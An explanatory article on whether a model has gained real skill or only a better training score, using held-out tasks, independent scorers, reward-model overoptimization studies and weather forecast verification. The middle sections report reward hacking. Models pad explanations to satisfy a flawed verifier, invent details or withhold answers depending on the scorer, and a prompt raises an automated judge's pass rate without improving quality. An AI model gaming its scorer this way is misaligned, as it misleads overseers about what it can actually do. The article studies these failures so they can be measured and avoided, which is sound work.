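# Testing whether a model has learned a skill or only its training objective: held-out tasks and independent scoring

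## What is the difference between a better training score and more skill?

Training a machine learning model adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that its outputs score better on a chosen measure. The model produces an output for each example, and a program grades it, often by comparing it with a known right answer. An algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the grade. After many thousands of these steps, the average grade has usually risen. Because training is designed to raise this grade, the increase is weak evidence about anything else, such as how the model will perform on new problems or how a different judge would rate its work.

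The training objective is the quantity that training pushes a model to improve. It may be a loss, which should fall, or a reward, which should rise. The training scorer computes that quantity, and it can be a formula such as the average squared error, a suite of automated tests for computer code, or a second model that grades answers. "Skill" here means the ability to do well on new tasks by a standard that training did not aim at. Developers usually hope that skill improves along with the training score, but measuring it requires care in choosing both the tasks and the scorer.

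### Training, validation and test sets

Developers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit the model's weights on the training set and use the validation set to make other choices, such as how large the model should be and when to stop training. They use the test set only once, after every decision is final. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares the validation set to a mock exam and the test set to the college entrance exam. The comparison fits because a student who studies based on mock results also learns something about that particular mock exam.

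Validation scores also tend to overstate a model's skill, because developers adapt their choices to the validation set even though the weights never adapt to it directly. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) notes that models often do significantly better on validation data than on test data, and describes such models as overfit, meaning they have captured patterns that exist only in the data used to build them.

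Google DeepMind's researchers split their data by date when they built GraphCast, a machine-learned global weather model (*GraphCast*, 2022). They fitted the model to weather from 1979 to 2015, chose its architecture and settings using data from 2016 and 2017, and kept 2018 to 2021 for the test. Neither the researchers nor the training software had access to the test years until development ended. The researchers put the test years last because a real forecast cannot use information from the future.

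### New tasks of the same kind and of another kind

A model generalises if it does well on tasks outside its training set. The usual formal statement supposes that the model, f, will meet inputs X with true outcomes Y, drawn at random from some population of future cases. If L measures the loss on one case, the quantity of interest is the expected loss over that population:

R(f) = E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

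Nobody can directly compute a model's average loss across all the cases people will use it for, so developers average its loss over a test set instead. The test average is a fair estimate only if the test cases look like a sample of those uses.

What counts as a new case therefore depends on the claim. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of brain-wave recordings cut into short segments. If segments from one person land in both the training set and the test set, the test measures how well the model reads new segments from people in its training data. A hospital that wants to diagnose new patients needs a test that keeps all of a person's segments in one set or the other. Repeating the wrong split many times gives a very stable score, but that score still measures performance on the easier task of reading segments from familiar people.

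A larger difficulty is distribution shift, in which the later tasks differ in kind from the training tasks. The diagnostic model may move to a hospital with different scanners, or a coding model trained on short exercises may be used on a large company's software. A test set drawn from the same pool as the training set will not reveal the resulting loss of performance. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) observes that real applications often violate the assumption that test and training data share a distribution. A claim that a model generalises is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kinds of tasks the model generalises to.

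### Three ways a check loses its independence

A check is good evidence of skill when training could have improved its result only by improving the skill. A check can fail to meet this condition if it shares tasks or a scorer with training, or if its results have already been used to help choose the model.

Sometimes the overlap between training and test tasks is easy to see. In *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026), researchers ran three machine-learned weather models from 772 starting dates between 1979 and 2025. Of these, 648 fall in 2017 or earlier, within the training years of all three models. The researchers were comparing how the models reproduce certain physical relationships, and they warn readers to consider the overlap when judging absolute forecast performance. One of the models, the operational version of GraphCast, had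 further training on data from 2016 to 2021, so the years used as a clean test in the original GraphCast paper are no longer held out for this version.

Overlap between training and test data can also be hard to notice. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026), in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, consider a forecaster who trains on one set of observations and checks against another, such as rain gauge readings, from the same years. Both sets describe the same weather, so the check is not a separate test. Similarly, data from another country is not new to a model that trained on the whole globe.

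Data preparation can also raise a score without adding skill. Baygin and colleagues explain that with 10,000 measurements of pure noise and 60 random labels, some measurements will seem to match the labels by luck. If an analyst picks the best matches before splitting the data, the test labels influence the model. In their teaching scenario, accuracy drops from 93.3% to 51.7%, about what a coin toss would give, when the analyst selects measurements using only the training data.

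A test can use entirely new tasks and still score them with the same measure used in training. For example, in *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, Olivetti and Messori (2024) compared two machine-learned weather models, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with the leading physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. One of their main measures was root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. The machine-learned models had been trained to reduce that same error, so Olivetti and Messori write that "evaluating against RMSE is not a fully independent benchmark."

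Pangu-Weather's developers trained it on data from 1979 to 2017 and validated it on 2018 and 2019, and the comparison used 2020. A low RMSE in 2020 is therefore evidence that the model can keep squared errors small on weather it has not seen. It leaves open whether the model has other forecasting skills and whether the comparison was fair to the physics-based model. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* that a machine-learned model can be trained directly on the loss function used to score a comparison, while a physics-based model cannot.

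When forecasters computed scores only after issuing a forecast, they had little reason to worry that a better score might not mean more skill. Many AI systems now use the same scores during training, so the choice of score shapes the forecasts, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025). Some scores lead to forecasts that are too smooth, and others to forecasts of too much rain.

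The remaining way a test set can lose its independence is for a team to make choices based on its results. Suppose a team trains a model on the years 2000 to 2020, tests it on 2021 to 2025, and then picks the input features that did best on 2021 to 2025. Aitken and colleagues use this as a cautionary example. The team still calls those years a held-out test set, but the reported performance is too high, and the forecasts disappoint in use. Picking the best test result among many candidates selects partly for quality and partly for luck, which is why a test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, concludes that whether data counts as a test set depends on how people use it, not on what they call it.

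GraphCast's split by date protects against test tasks appearing in training and against choices guided by the test, but not against using the same scorer for both training and testing. These defences are separate, but a developer who has one may easily assume they have the others.

### Dividing a gain into skill and two gaps

We can measure the effect of training in four ways, because the tasks and the scorer can each be old or new. Suppose a company trains a model to write short programs. The training scorer is the set of automated tests that comes with each exercise, and the score is the percentage of exercises passed. The company also has an independent scorer, meaning one it didn't use to train the model or to choose among its versions. This scorer is a stricter set of tests written by other engineers. The new tasks are held-out tasks, meaning exercises the company didn't use in training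 or in any choice during development.

| Gain in pass rate, in points | Training scorer | Independent scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 20 (from 40 to 60) | 8 (from 36 to 44) |
| New tasks | 14 (from 38 to 52) | 5 (from 35 to 40) |

The company's training logs show the 20. On new exercises, under the same scorer, the gain is 14. The missing 6 points are the task gap, the part of the gain that appears on training tasks but not on new ones. The model may have memorised some answers, or picked up habits that suit only those exercises. When the stricter tests judge the same new exercises, the gain is 5. The missing 9 points are the scorer gap, the part of the gain on new tasks that the training scorer reports and an independent scorer does not. Perhaps the model has learned to write programs that handle the inputs its usual tests try and fail on others. So:

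20 = 5 (skill) + 9 (scorer gap) + 6 (task gap)

This is arithmetic, not a published theorem, and the gaps add up correctly whatever numbers go into the table. The size of each gap depends on what is held fixed while the other thing changes. The convention here is to change the tasks first and the scorer second. If the scorer changed first, the score would go from 20 to 8 to 5, and the company would attribute 12 points to the scorer and 3 to the tasks. Either order is valid, but anyone who compares gaps between two models should use the same order for both.

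The top right cell is not needed for the sum, but it helps show what went wrong. In this example the model earns only 8 points under the stricter tests even on exercises it practised, so most of the problem lies in the training scorer. If that cell were 19, the model would have learned to write sound programs for the practised exercises but failed to transfer that ability to new ones. More varied exercises might fix that, but they would do little for a model whose training rewards programs that merely pass weak tests. Such a model may be heading for overoptimisation, where further optimising an imperfect score stops improving the quality it was meant to measure, or makes it worse.

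The 5-point gain in skill depends on the choice of independent scorer. A panel of programmers who cared about readability might have found a gain of 10 points, or none. An independent scorer can also be a bad one. Grading programs by coin toss would be independent of training, but it would show no gain for any model, so the whole 14 points would look like a scorer gap. The 5-point figure also depends on the new tasks. If these are short exercises like the old ones, the result doesn't establish how much the model has improved on large software projects, which would need another row in the table.

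A higher score can also be due to chance. With 100 new exercises, a pass rate of 40% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a gain of 5 points could easily be luck. Similar exercises provide less information than the same number of independent ones. In a comparable case, Baygin and colleagues calculate that 600 brain-wave segments from 30 people, with a correlation of 0.6 between segments from the same person, hold about as much information as 48 independent segments.

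### Skill as forecasters define it

Weather forecasters have long used "skill" in a stricter sense, because a forecast can be accurate simply when the weather is easy to predict. Anyone can be right about clear skies over a desert in the dry season. A guide to verification methods by a working group of the World Meteorological Organization, JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast that takes little or no expertise to make. The usual references are climatology, the long-run average for the place, and persistence, which assumes that the latest observation will repeat itself. The skill score expresses the improvement over the reference as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

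skill score = (forecast's score − reference's score) / (perfect score − reference's score)

A perfect forecast gets 1, a forecast no better than the reference gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative number.

The guide includes ten days of temperature forecasts with the temperatures that followed. The errors range from 1 to 6 degrees, and the mean squared error is 10. Suppose the long-run average is 14 °C. Forecasting 14 °C every day would have given a mean squared error of 50.8. A perfect forecast has an error of 0, so the skill score is (10 − 50.8) / (0 − 50.8), or about 0.80. This means the mean squared error of the forecasts was about four fifths lower than that of forecasting the long-run average every day.

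The skill score also depends on the reference method. Persistence, which repeats yesterday's temperature, needs a previous day, so the comparison drops day one. Over the remaining nine days, the same forecasts score 0.77 against climatology and 0.74 against persistence, because persistence happened to be the better of the two naive methods. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* reports general agreement that the most accurate naive method should be the reference, and adds that a weighted mix of climatology and persistence does better than either alone.

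A weak reference inflates a forecast's skill score. Gneiting and colleagues warn that this can happen when unlike cases are pooled. If the reference is a single average for the whole year, a forecast can easily beat it just by predicting that July will be warmer than January. They recommend averages that vary by place and season. The reference should also be as good as the models that are freely available. Aitken and colleagues imagine an official who pays millions for a rainfall model that beats climatology by 30%, unaware that open-source models beat the same climatology by 45%.

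The formula also works for the model that writes programs, where a natural reference is the same model before training. On training tasks under the training scorer, its pass rate rose from 40% to 60%, which gives a skill score of 20/60, or 0.33. On new tasks under the independent scorer, it rose from 35% to 40%, which gives 5/65, or 0.08. Comparing against the reference removes credit for easy tasks, but the formula can't correct for scores that come from the wrong tasks or the wrong scorer.

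## Why can the training score rise when skill on new tasks does not?

A training score can rise without a matching rise in skill for several reasons, and each needs a different check. Memorising training examples produces a task gap, which shows up on ordinary held-out tasks. Shortcuts and the related problem of underspecification usually show up only when the model is tested on tasks of a different kind. Errors in the scorer produce a scorer gap, which only an independent scorer can reveal.

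### Memorising the training examples

A program that stored every training question with its answer would get a perfect training score but fail on any other question. A large neural network has enough weights to memorise some answers this way, and training reinforces this because a memorised answer lowers the loss on its example as well as a general rule does. Repeated passes over the same examples make the problem worse by giving the network more chances to fit their accidental details.

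Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that repeating the same training data can improve performance on new examples very little. They trained reward models, which score a language model's answers by predicting which of two answers a judge would prefer. After one pass over 2,000 comparisons, the loss on held-out comparisons was 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same number of training steps, gave 0.655.

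Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Here the measure is the score on a finite set of examples, and the goal is to do well on all other examples. Held-out tasks reveal overfitting unless contamination has put them in the training data.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner only for patients who are too ill to leave their beds. A model that recognises portable scans will correctly label many of these patients as seriously ill. It will also do so for held-out patients from the same hospital, so the usual test shows no task gap. At a clinic that uses portable scanners for everyone, the same model will raise many false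 alarms.

The best-known shortcut for language models is length. If longer answers were usually better in a reward model's training data, the reward model may score long answers highly even when the extra length adds nothing. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists neat formatting, an authoritative tone and agreement with the user as other shortcuts.

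Underspecification means that many different models can fit the training data and the test set equally well, so small chance differences in training determine which one the developer gets. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named the problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used to initialize the models and order the training data. The classifiers scored almost the same on the standard test but differed much more on altered images, or on eye photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

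The same thing happens with models that act as scorers. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, built reward models from two open model families, Qwen and Llama, using the same pool of comparisons. The Qwen version learned faster, so they gave it less data until both picked the better of two held-out answers 79.8% of the time. They then trained language models against each scorer. Before this training, the language models invented details in 83% and 95% of cases when asked about studies, laws and companies that do not exist, and left 10% and 21% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. After training with the Qwen scorer, they invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. With the Llama scorer, they did so in 17% and 30% of cases, but left 67% and 98% of the factual questions unanswered. A developer could not have predicted from the matching accuracy figures which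 scorer would lead to which behaviour.

### Errors in the scorer

A scorer can also be wrong about some outputs, and optimisation tends to find those outputs. Fixed formulas have this weakness too. Squared error favours weather maps that are too smooth, and test suites can pass broken programs.

The effect is easiest to see in best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to a question and a scorer returns the one it scores highest. Suppose 50% of the model's answers are plainly wrong and score 0, 45% are right and score 1, and 5% are wrong but full of confident detail and score 2. The returned answer is right only if the n candidates include at least one that scores 1 and none that score 2, which has probability 0.95ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ.

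| Candidates (n) | Average score of the returned answer | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 45% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 65% |
| 4 | 1.12 | 75% |
| 8 | 1.33 | 66% |
| 16 | 1.56 | 44% |
| 64 | 1.96 | 4% |

The score rises at every step, while quality peaks at around four candidates and then falls sharply. The language model doesn't change, but a wider search is more likely to turn up one of the rare overrated answers, and one is enough because the search picks the answer with the highest score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from someone who has overestimated the item's value.

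#### The Gao, Schulman and Hilton experiment

Researchers had often seen this pattern, but measuring it takes many human judgements, which are expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion weights, the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on these labels. Then they optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

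They optimised using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its new and original behaviour. If π₀(y) is the original probability of an answer y, and π(y) is the probability after optimisation, then

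KL = E[ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

where the average runs over answers from the optimised model. The KL divergence is 0 when nothing has changed. For best-of-n they computed it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for 10 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. Because KL behaves like a squared distance, they defined d as its square root. The gain in gold score, R, then followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

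reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly the scorer's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 150 candidates, with a gain of 1. At 22,000 candidates, d is 3 and the gain falls to 0.75. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

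The form of the best-of-n curve was chosen using data from up to 1,000 candidates, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so quality peaked later and higher. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 they did little better than guessing. A language model with 6 billion weights gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same distance, with about the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

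Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so the distance d can't be used to compare the two methods. Gao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its original behaviour. The penalty had an effect like stopping training early, and it did not change the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

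#### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random scoring error alone cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus noise, where quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. When optimisation raises the proxy score, expected true quality still rises by a fixed fraction of that amount, Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, expected quality rises half as much as the proxy score.

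Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to distribution shift within the scorer. As optimisation continues, the language model's answers resemble the proxy's training data less and less, and patterns such as "longer is better" stop holding. They think noise affects α and distribution shift accounts for most of β.

#### The gold model makes mistakes too

One of their examples shows that the gold scores are not fully reliable. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge answer.

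Most people would say the sponge is the right answer. The experiment measures how far a small model drifts from the larger one that supplied its training labels, and human judgement may differ from both. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that reward models may share errors.

### How much does the pattern depend on the setup?

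The reinforcement learning curve also appears in training without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues studied methods that train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts. The curve fitted their results with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for length during training did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

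A test with fixed answers can also replace the gold model. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) applied best-of-n to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, with up to 48 candidates per question. The reward model's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. This is stronger evidence than a second reward model could give, because style doesn't affect whether an answer matches the key.

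*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) presents a theory in which the best possible gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. A small K limits the search, while a small M limits how well the proxy can guide it. Once M is the limit, searching further risks overoptimisation.

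They tested the theory's prediction about data with a gold model of 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. On new prompts, the peak gold score closely followed √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Log M fit almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the peak rises slowly with more data. If the theory is right, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the peak by only about 41%.

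Quality also doesn't usually fall steeply under ordinary training settings. Wang, Du and colleagues trained their models by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and judged them with two gold reward models. Quality stopped improving partway through training, but it fell by at most 0.1 standard deviations from its peak. The proxy score kept rising, and by the end 41% to 66% of its gain was not matched by a gain in the gold score. They measured this on held-out prompts, so these percentages are the scorer gap as a share of the proxy score's gain on new tasks. They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, and quality did fall further when they loosened the penalty. This agrees with the finding that a penalty acts like stopping training early.

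### An experiment with an exact scorer

All of these studies share a weakness, because the independent scorer is either another model or a benchmark that covers only part of the task. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar V, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this weakness by using a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. The model explains decisions made by access rules, which allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. These features have 124,416 possible combinations. For each decision, a program can list every smallest set of features that settles it regardless of the other features' values.

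The true score measures whether an explanation cites the features that matter and leaves out those that don't. It combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a sufficient set that the explanation cites. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights for 150 steps against several flawed verifiers, programs or models that check each answer and return a reward. They then measured true scores on 96 cases from rule sets the model had never trained on. The starting score was 0.731.

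| Verifier used in training | Its flaw | Final true score (one figure per run) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.692 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Random errors, 5% per feature | Misreads citations | 0.821 |
| Random errors, 15% per feature | Misreads citations | 0.678, 0.648 |
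| Outdated rules | One rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model as judge | Scores slightly too low | 0.865 |

The exact verifier's two runs averaged 0.871. With the sufficiency verifier, both runs ended below the starting point. That verifier checks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, so adding features can never lower the score, and the model learned to pad its explanations. In one run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In the other, the flawed verifier gave an average of 0.940 on the held-out cases, against a true score of 0.667, so a test on new cases with the training scorer would have made the model look excellent.

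The decision-only verifier failed differently. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision and therefore got full marks, so in 137 of the 150 steps the model had no difference in score to learn from.

Three of the flawed verifiers did little or no harm. Runs with the outdated-rules and language-model verifiers ended close to those with the exact verifier. One run with the coarse-category verifier ended 0.065 below the exact-verifier average. That is slightly outside the range the researchers had set in advance for "harmless", but the two exact-verifier runs also differ by about 0.065.

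#### What predicted the damage

Before any training, the researchers measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations. They also recorded whether it scored too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). If s is the selection error, and u is the share of training steps in which the candidates received different scores, the damage relative to exact training was roughly

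damage ≈ 1.81 × s × u for optimistic verifiers

damage ≈ 0.77 × s × u for pessimistic verifiers

With s = 0.1 and u = 0.5, the loss is about 0.09 for an optimistic verifier and 0.04 for a pessimistic one. Arunkumar V and colleagues suggest that an optimistic verifier rewards a bad habit that the model can easily learn, such as padding. A pessimistic verifier marks down good answers, which wastes effort but does not push the model towards any particular behaviour.

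The numbers in these formulas should not be applied to other systems. The researchers fitted them after the runs had finished. When they repeated the sufficiency runs with other software and settings, the damage was positive in all ten runs and clearly so in seven, but it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. None of the several explanations they tested accounted for the difference. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for a given selection error, though the second set of runs was too small to show how much more. All of these results come from small models on one kind of task.

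### When an imperfect scorer does no harm

A scorer can be badly wrong and still be safe to optimise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which the scorer adds the same constant to every true score. It still ranks the answers correctly, so best-of-n returns the same answers that a perfect scorer would choose. The outdated-rules verifier came close to this case. In one run its scores ended about 0.31 too low on average, and the model still reached 0.875.

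Even errors that change the ranking can be harmless if wrong answers still rank below right ones. In the best-of-n example above, suppose the showy wrong answers get 0.5 instead of 2. The scorer still overrates them, but they now rank below the right answers, so the returned answer is right with probability 1 − 0.55ⁿ. This probability passes 99% at n = 8 and keeps rising with n. In the original example, the scorer misjudged only one answer in twenty, but it ranked those wrong answers above the right ones, which ruined the results at n = 64.

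Wahi adds that how far a model has moved is a poor guide to the danger, because a small change can be enough to reach a nearby exploitable flaw. In one production system, a revised prompt used the vocabulary that an automated judge favoured. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

#### The possible shapes of the curve

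Khalaf and colleagues set out what can happen as optimisation against a fixed scorer gets stronger. Rank all possible answers by proxy score, and let u be an answer's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. If r(u) is the average true quality at that position, then best-of-n has an expected quality of

∫ r(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ puts more and more weight on the top of the ranking as n grows, so what happens there eventually decides the outcome. They distinguish four regimes:

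- True quality improves throughout.
- It improves and then falls, which they call reward hacking.
- It falls and then improves, which they call reward grokking.
- It falls from the start, and the best policy is not to optimise at all.

They also state a theorem that true quality can change direction at most once, whatever its relation to the proxy score. That looks too strong. In the best-of-n example, if one answer in 10,000, drawn from the showy group, is right and scores 3, the chance of a right answer rises to 75% at four candidates, falls to about 4% at 64, and climbs back above 99% by 50,000. For best-of-n, the claim holds if r(u) changes direction only once. Real scorers may often be close to that on average, but not necessarily on single questions, as the sponge, tornado and pothole examples suggest.

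If there is a single peak, a developer can look for it with an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, which uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. In a synthetic test where the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of answers, a tuned, less greedy form of selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting from around 50 candidates. Because the method uses true scores, the developer needs other scores for the final check.

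### The case for trusting the training loss

People who train large language models could fairly object that training loss has been one of the most useful numbers in the field. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word or fragment that came next.

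If each passage appears only once in training, the model's loss on it is computed before the model has learned from it. Each new batch is therefore a small held-out test. Memorisation can't improve the result, and the gap between the training score and the score on new text of the same kind is close to zero. This argument is weaker when developers reuse their data or when the same passages appear on many web pages.

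This loss is also related to performance on other tasks. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text. When the text source, the architecture and the method of splitting text into tokens were the same, models with equal loss did about equally well on a range of other tasks. On some of those tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, so the loss can improve for a long time before a particular skill does.

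In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues built models that had the same pretraining loss but performed differently on later tasks. They did this by continuing to train after the loss stopped improving, using larger models, and changing the training algorithm. The experiments show that equal loss does not guarantee equal ability, but because they used simplified data, they don't show how often large commercial models with equal loss differ in ability.

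The evidence for reward models is weaker. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal held-out loss would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on, but they call their evidence for this weak. The Qwen and Llama scorers had equal held-out accuracy but opposite effects, which is a reason not to rely on any single average, though accuracy is a cruder measure than loss.

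On this evidence, pretraining loss is a good way to compare models built by the same recipe, but less dependable when the data or training method differs. The argument for relying on pretraining loss does not carry over to reinforcement learning. Developers can use fresh prompts at every step there too, which removes the advantage of memorising, but the model is still trained to raise the score it gets from a particular scorer. In the sufficiency runs, those scores were near-perfect while the explanations got worse.

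## How does forecast verification separate new information from tuning to a score?

A forecaster can improve a score without learning anything new about the weather. Multiplying every predicted anomaly (the difference from the long-run average) by 0.6, or adding half a degree to every temperature, may lower the average squared error. Such corrections can help users, but anyone with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can make them afterwards. New information about the weather has to come from better observations or a better model. Meteorologists and statisticians have several methods for telling a correction from new information, and the methods sometimes disagree.

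### Each score favours a particular forecast

Suppose there is a 60% chance of no rain tomorrow and a 40% chance of 10 mm. A forecaster who has to give a single number could choose the mean, 4 mm, or the median, 0 mm. A flood manager might prefer the 90% quantile, which is the smallest amount that rainfall has at least a 90% chance of not exceeding. Here it is 10 mm. Quantile loss at the 90% level penalizes a forecast by 0.9 for each millimetre it is too low and by 0.1 for each millimetre it is too high.

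| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected 90% quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm (median) | 40 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 4 mm (mean) | 24 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 10 mm (90% quantile) | 60 | 6.0 | 0.6 |

All three forecasts come from the same knowledge of tomorrow's rain, and each is the best under one score. Statisticians call a score consistent for the mean if forecasting the mean always gives the best expected score, and they use the same term for the median and for quantiles. In symbols, a score S, where lower is better, is consistent for a target t if

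E[ S(t, Y) ] ≤ E[ S(x, Y) ] for every other forecast x

where Y is the outcome. Squared error is consistent for the mean, absolute error for the median, and quantile loss for the matching quantile.

The meteorologists Murphy and Daan argued in 1985 that forecasters need a "directive" stating which quantity to forecast, and that the score should be consistent with it. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) illustrates the effect of a mismatch with a simulation of 100,000 days of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knew the process forecast its true mean each day, while a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had a lower squared error (5.07 versus 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 versus 0.97). A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who gave the median instead had an absolute error of 0.86, so the statistician did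 worse than the pessimist on that measure only because her forecast was aimed at a different score.

Specifying the quantity to forecast still leaves several scores to choose from. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) restates that the scores in the Bregman class are all consistent for the mean. These scores have the form φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x), where x is the forecast, y is the outcome and φ is a convex function. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error, and choosing φ(x) = −log x gives a score that economists use for forecasts of financial volatility. These scores agree on the ideal forecast, but they can rank two imperfect forecasts differently.

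Gneiting and colleagues ran a simulation that separates the effect of the target from the effect of knowledge. They drew 10,000 values of a "weather state" between 0 and 10, and for each one drew an outcome from a distribution whose mean and spread increased with the state. They made four series of forecasts: the state itself, and the mean, median and 90% quantile of the outcome given the state. All four contain the same information, because each series rises whenever the state rises, so anyone who knew the formula could recover the state from any of them.

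| Forecast series | RMSE | Mean absolute error | 90% quantile loss | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather state | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
| Mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90% quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

The RMSE ranges from 7.58 to 12.46, although the four series are equally informative. Potential CRPS, in the last column, is the same for all of them because it is calculated after converting each series into the best probability forecasts it can support. When Gneiting and colleagues used the same series to predict the square of the outcome, the 90% quantile scored best on all three error measures only because its numbers were larger.

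### Scores for probabilities

A forecaster who states probabilities doesn't have to choose between the mean and the median. For a yes-or-no event such as rain, the Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p expects a score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first part depends on p, and it is smallest when p = q, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. A score with this property is a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The absolute difference |p − y| is not proper because it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1.

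Gneiting and colleagues argue that training and testing on the same score matters much less when the forecasts are probabilities, because every strictly proper scoring rule rewards the same ideal forecast. This is a good reason to prefer probability forecasts, but the choice of rule still matters. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, points out that proper rules may rank forecasts differently when those forecasts fall short of the ideal in different ways.

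### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

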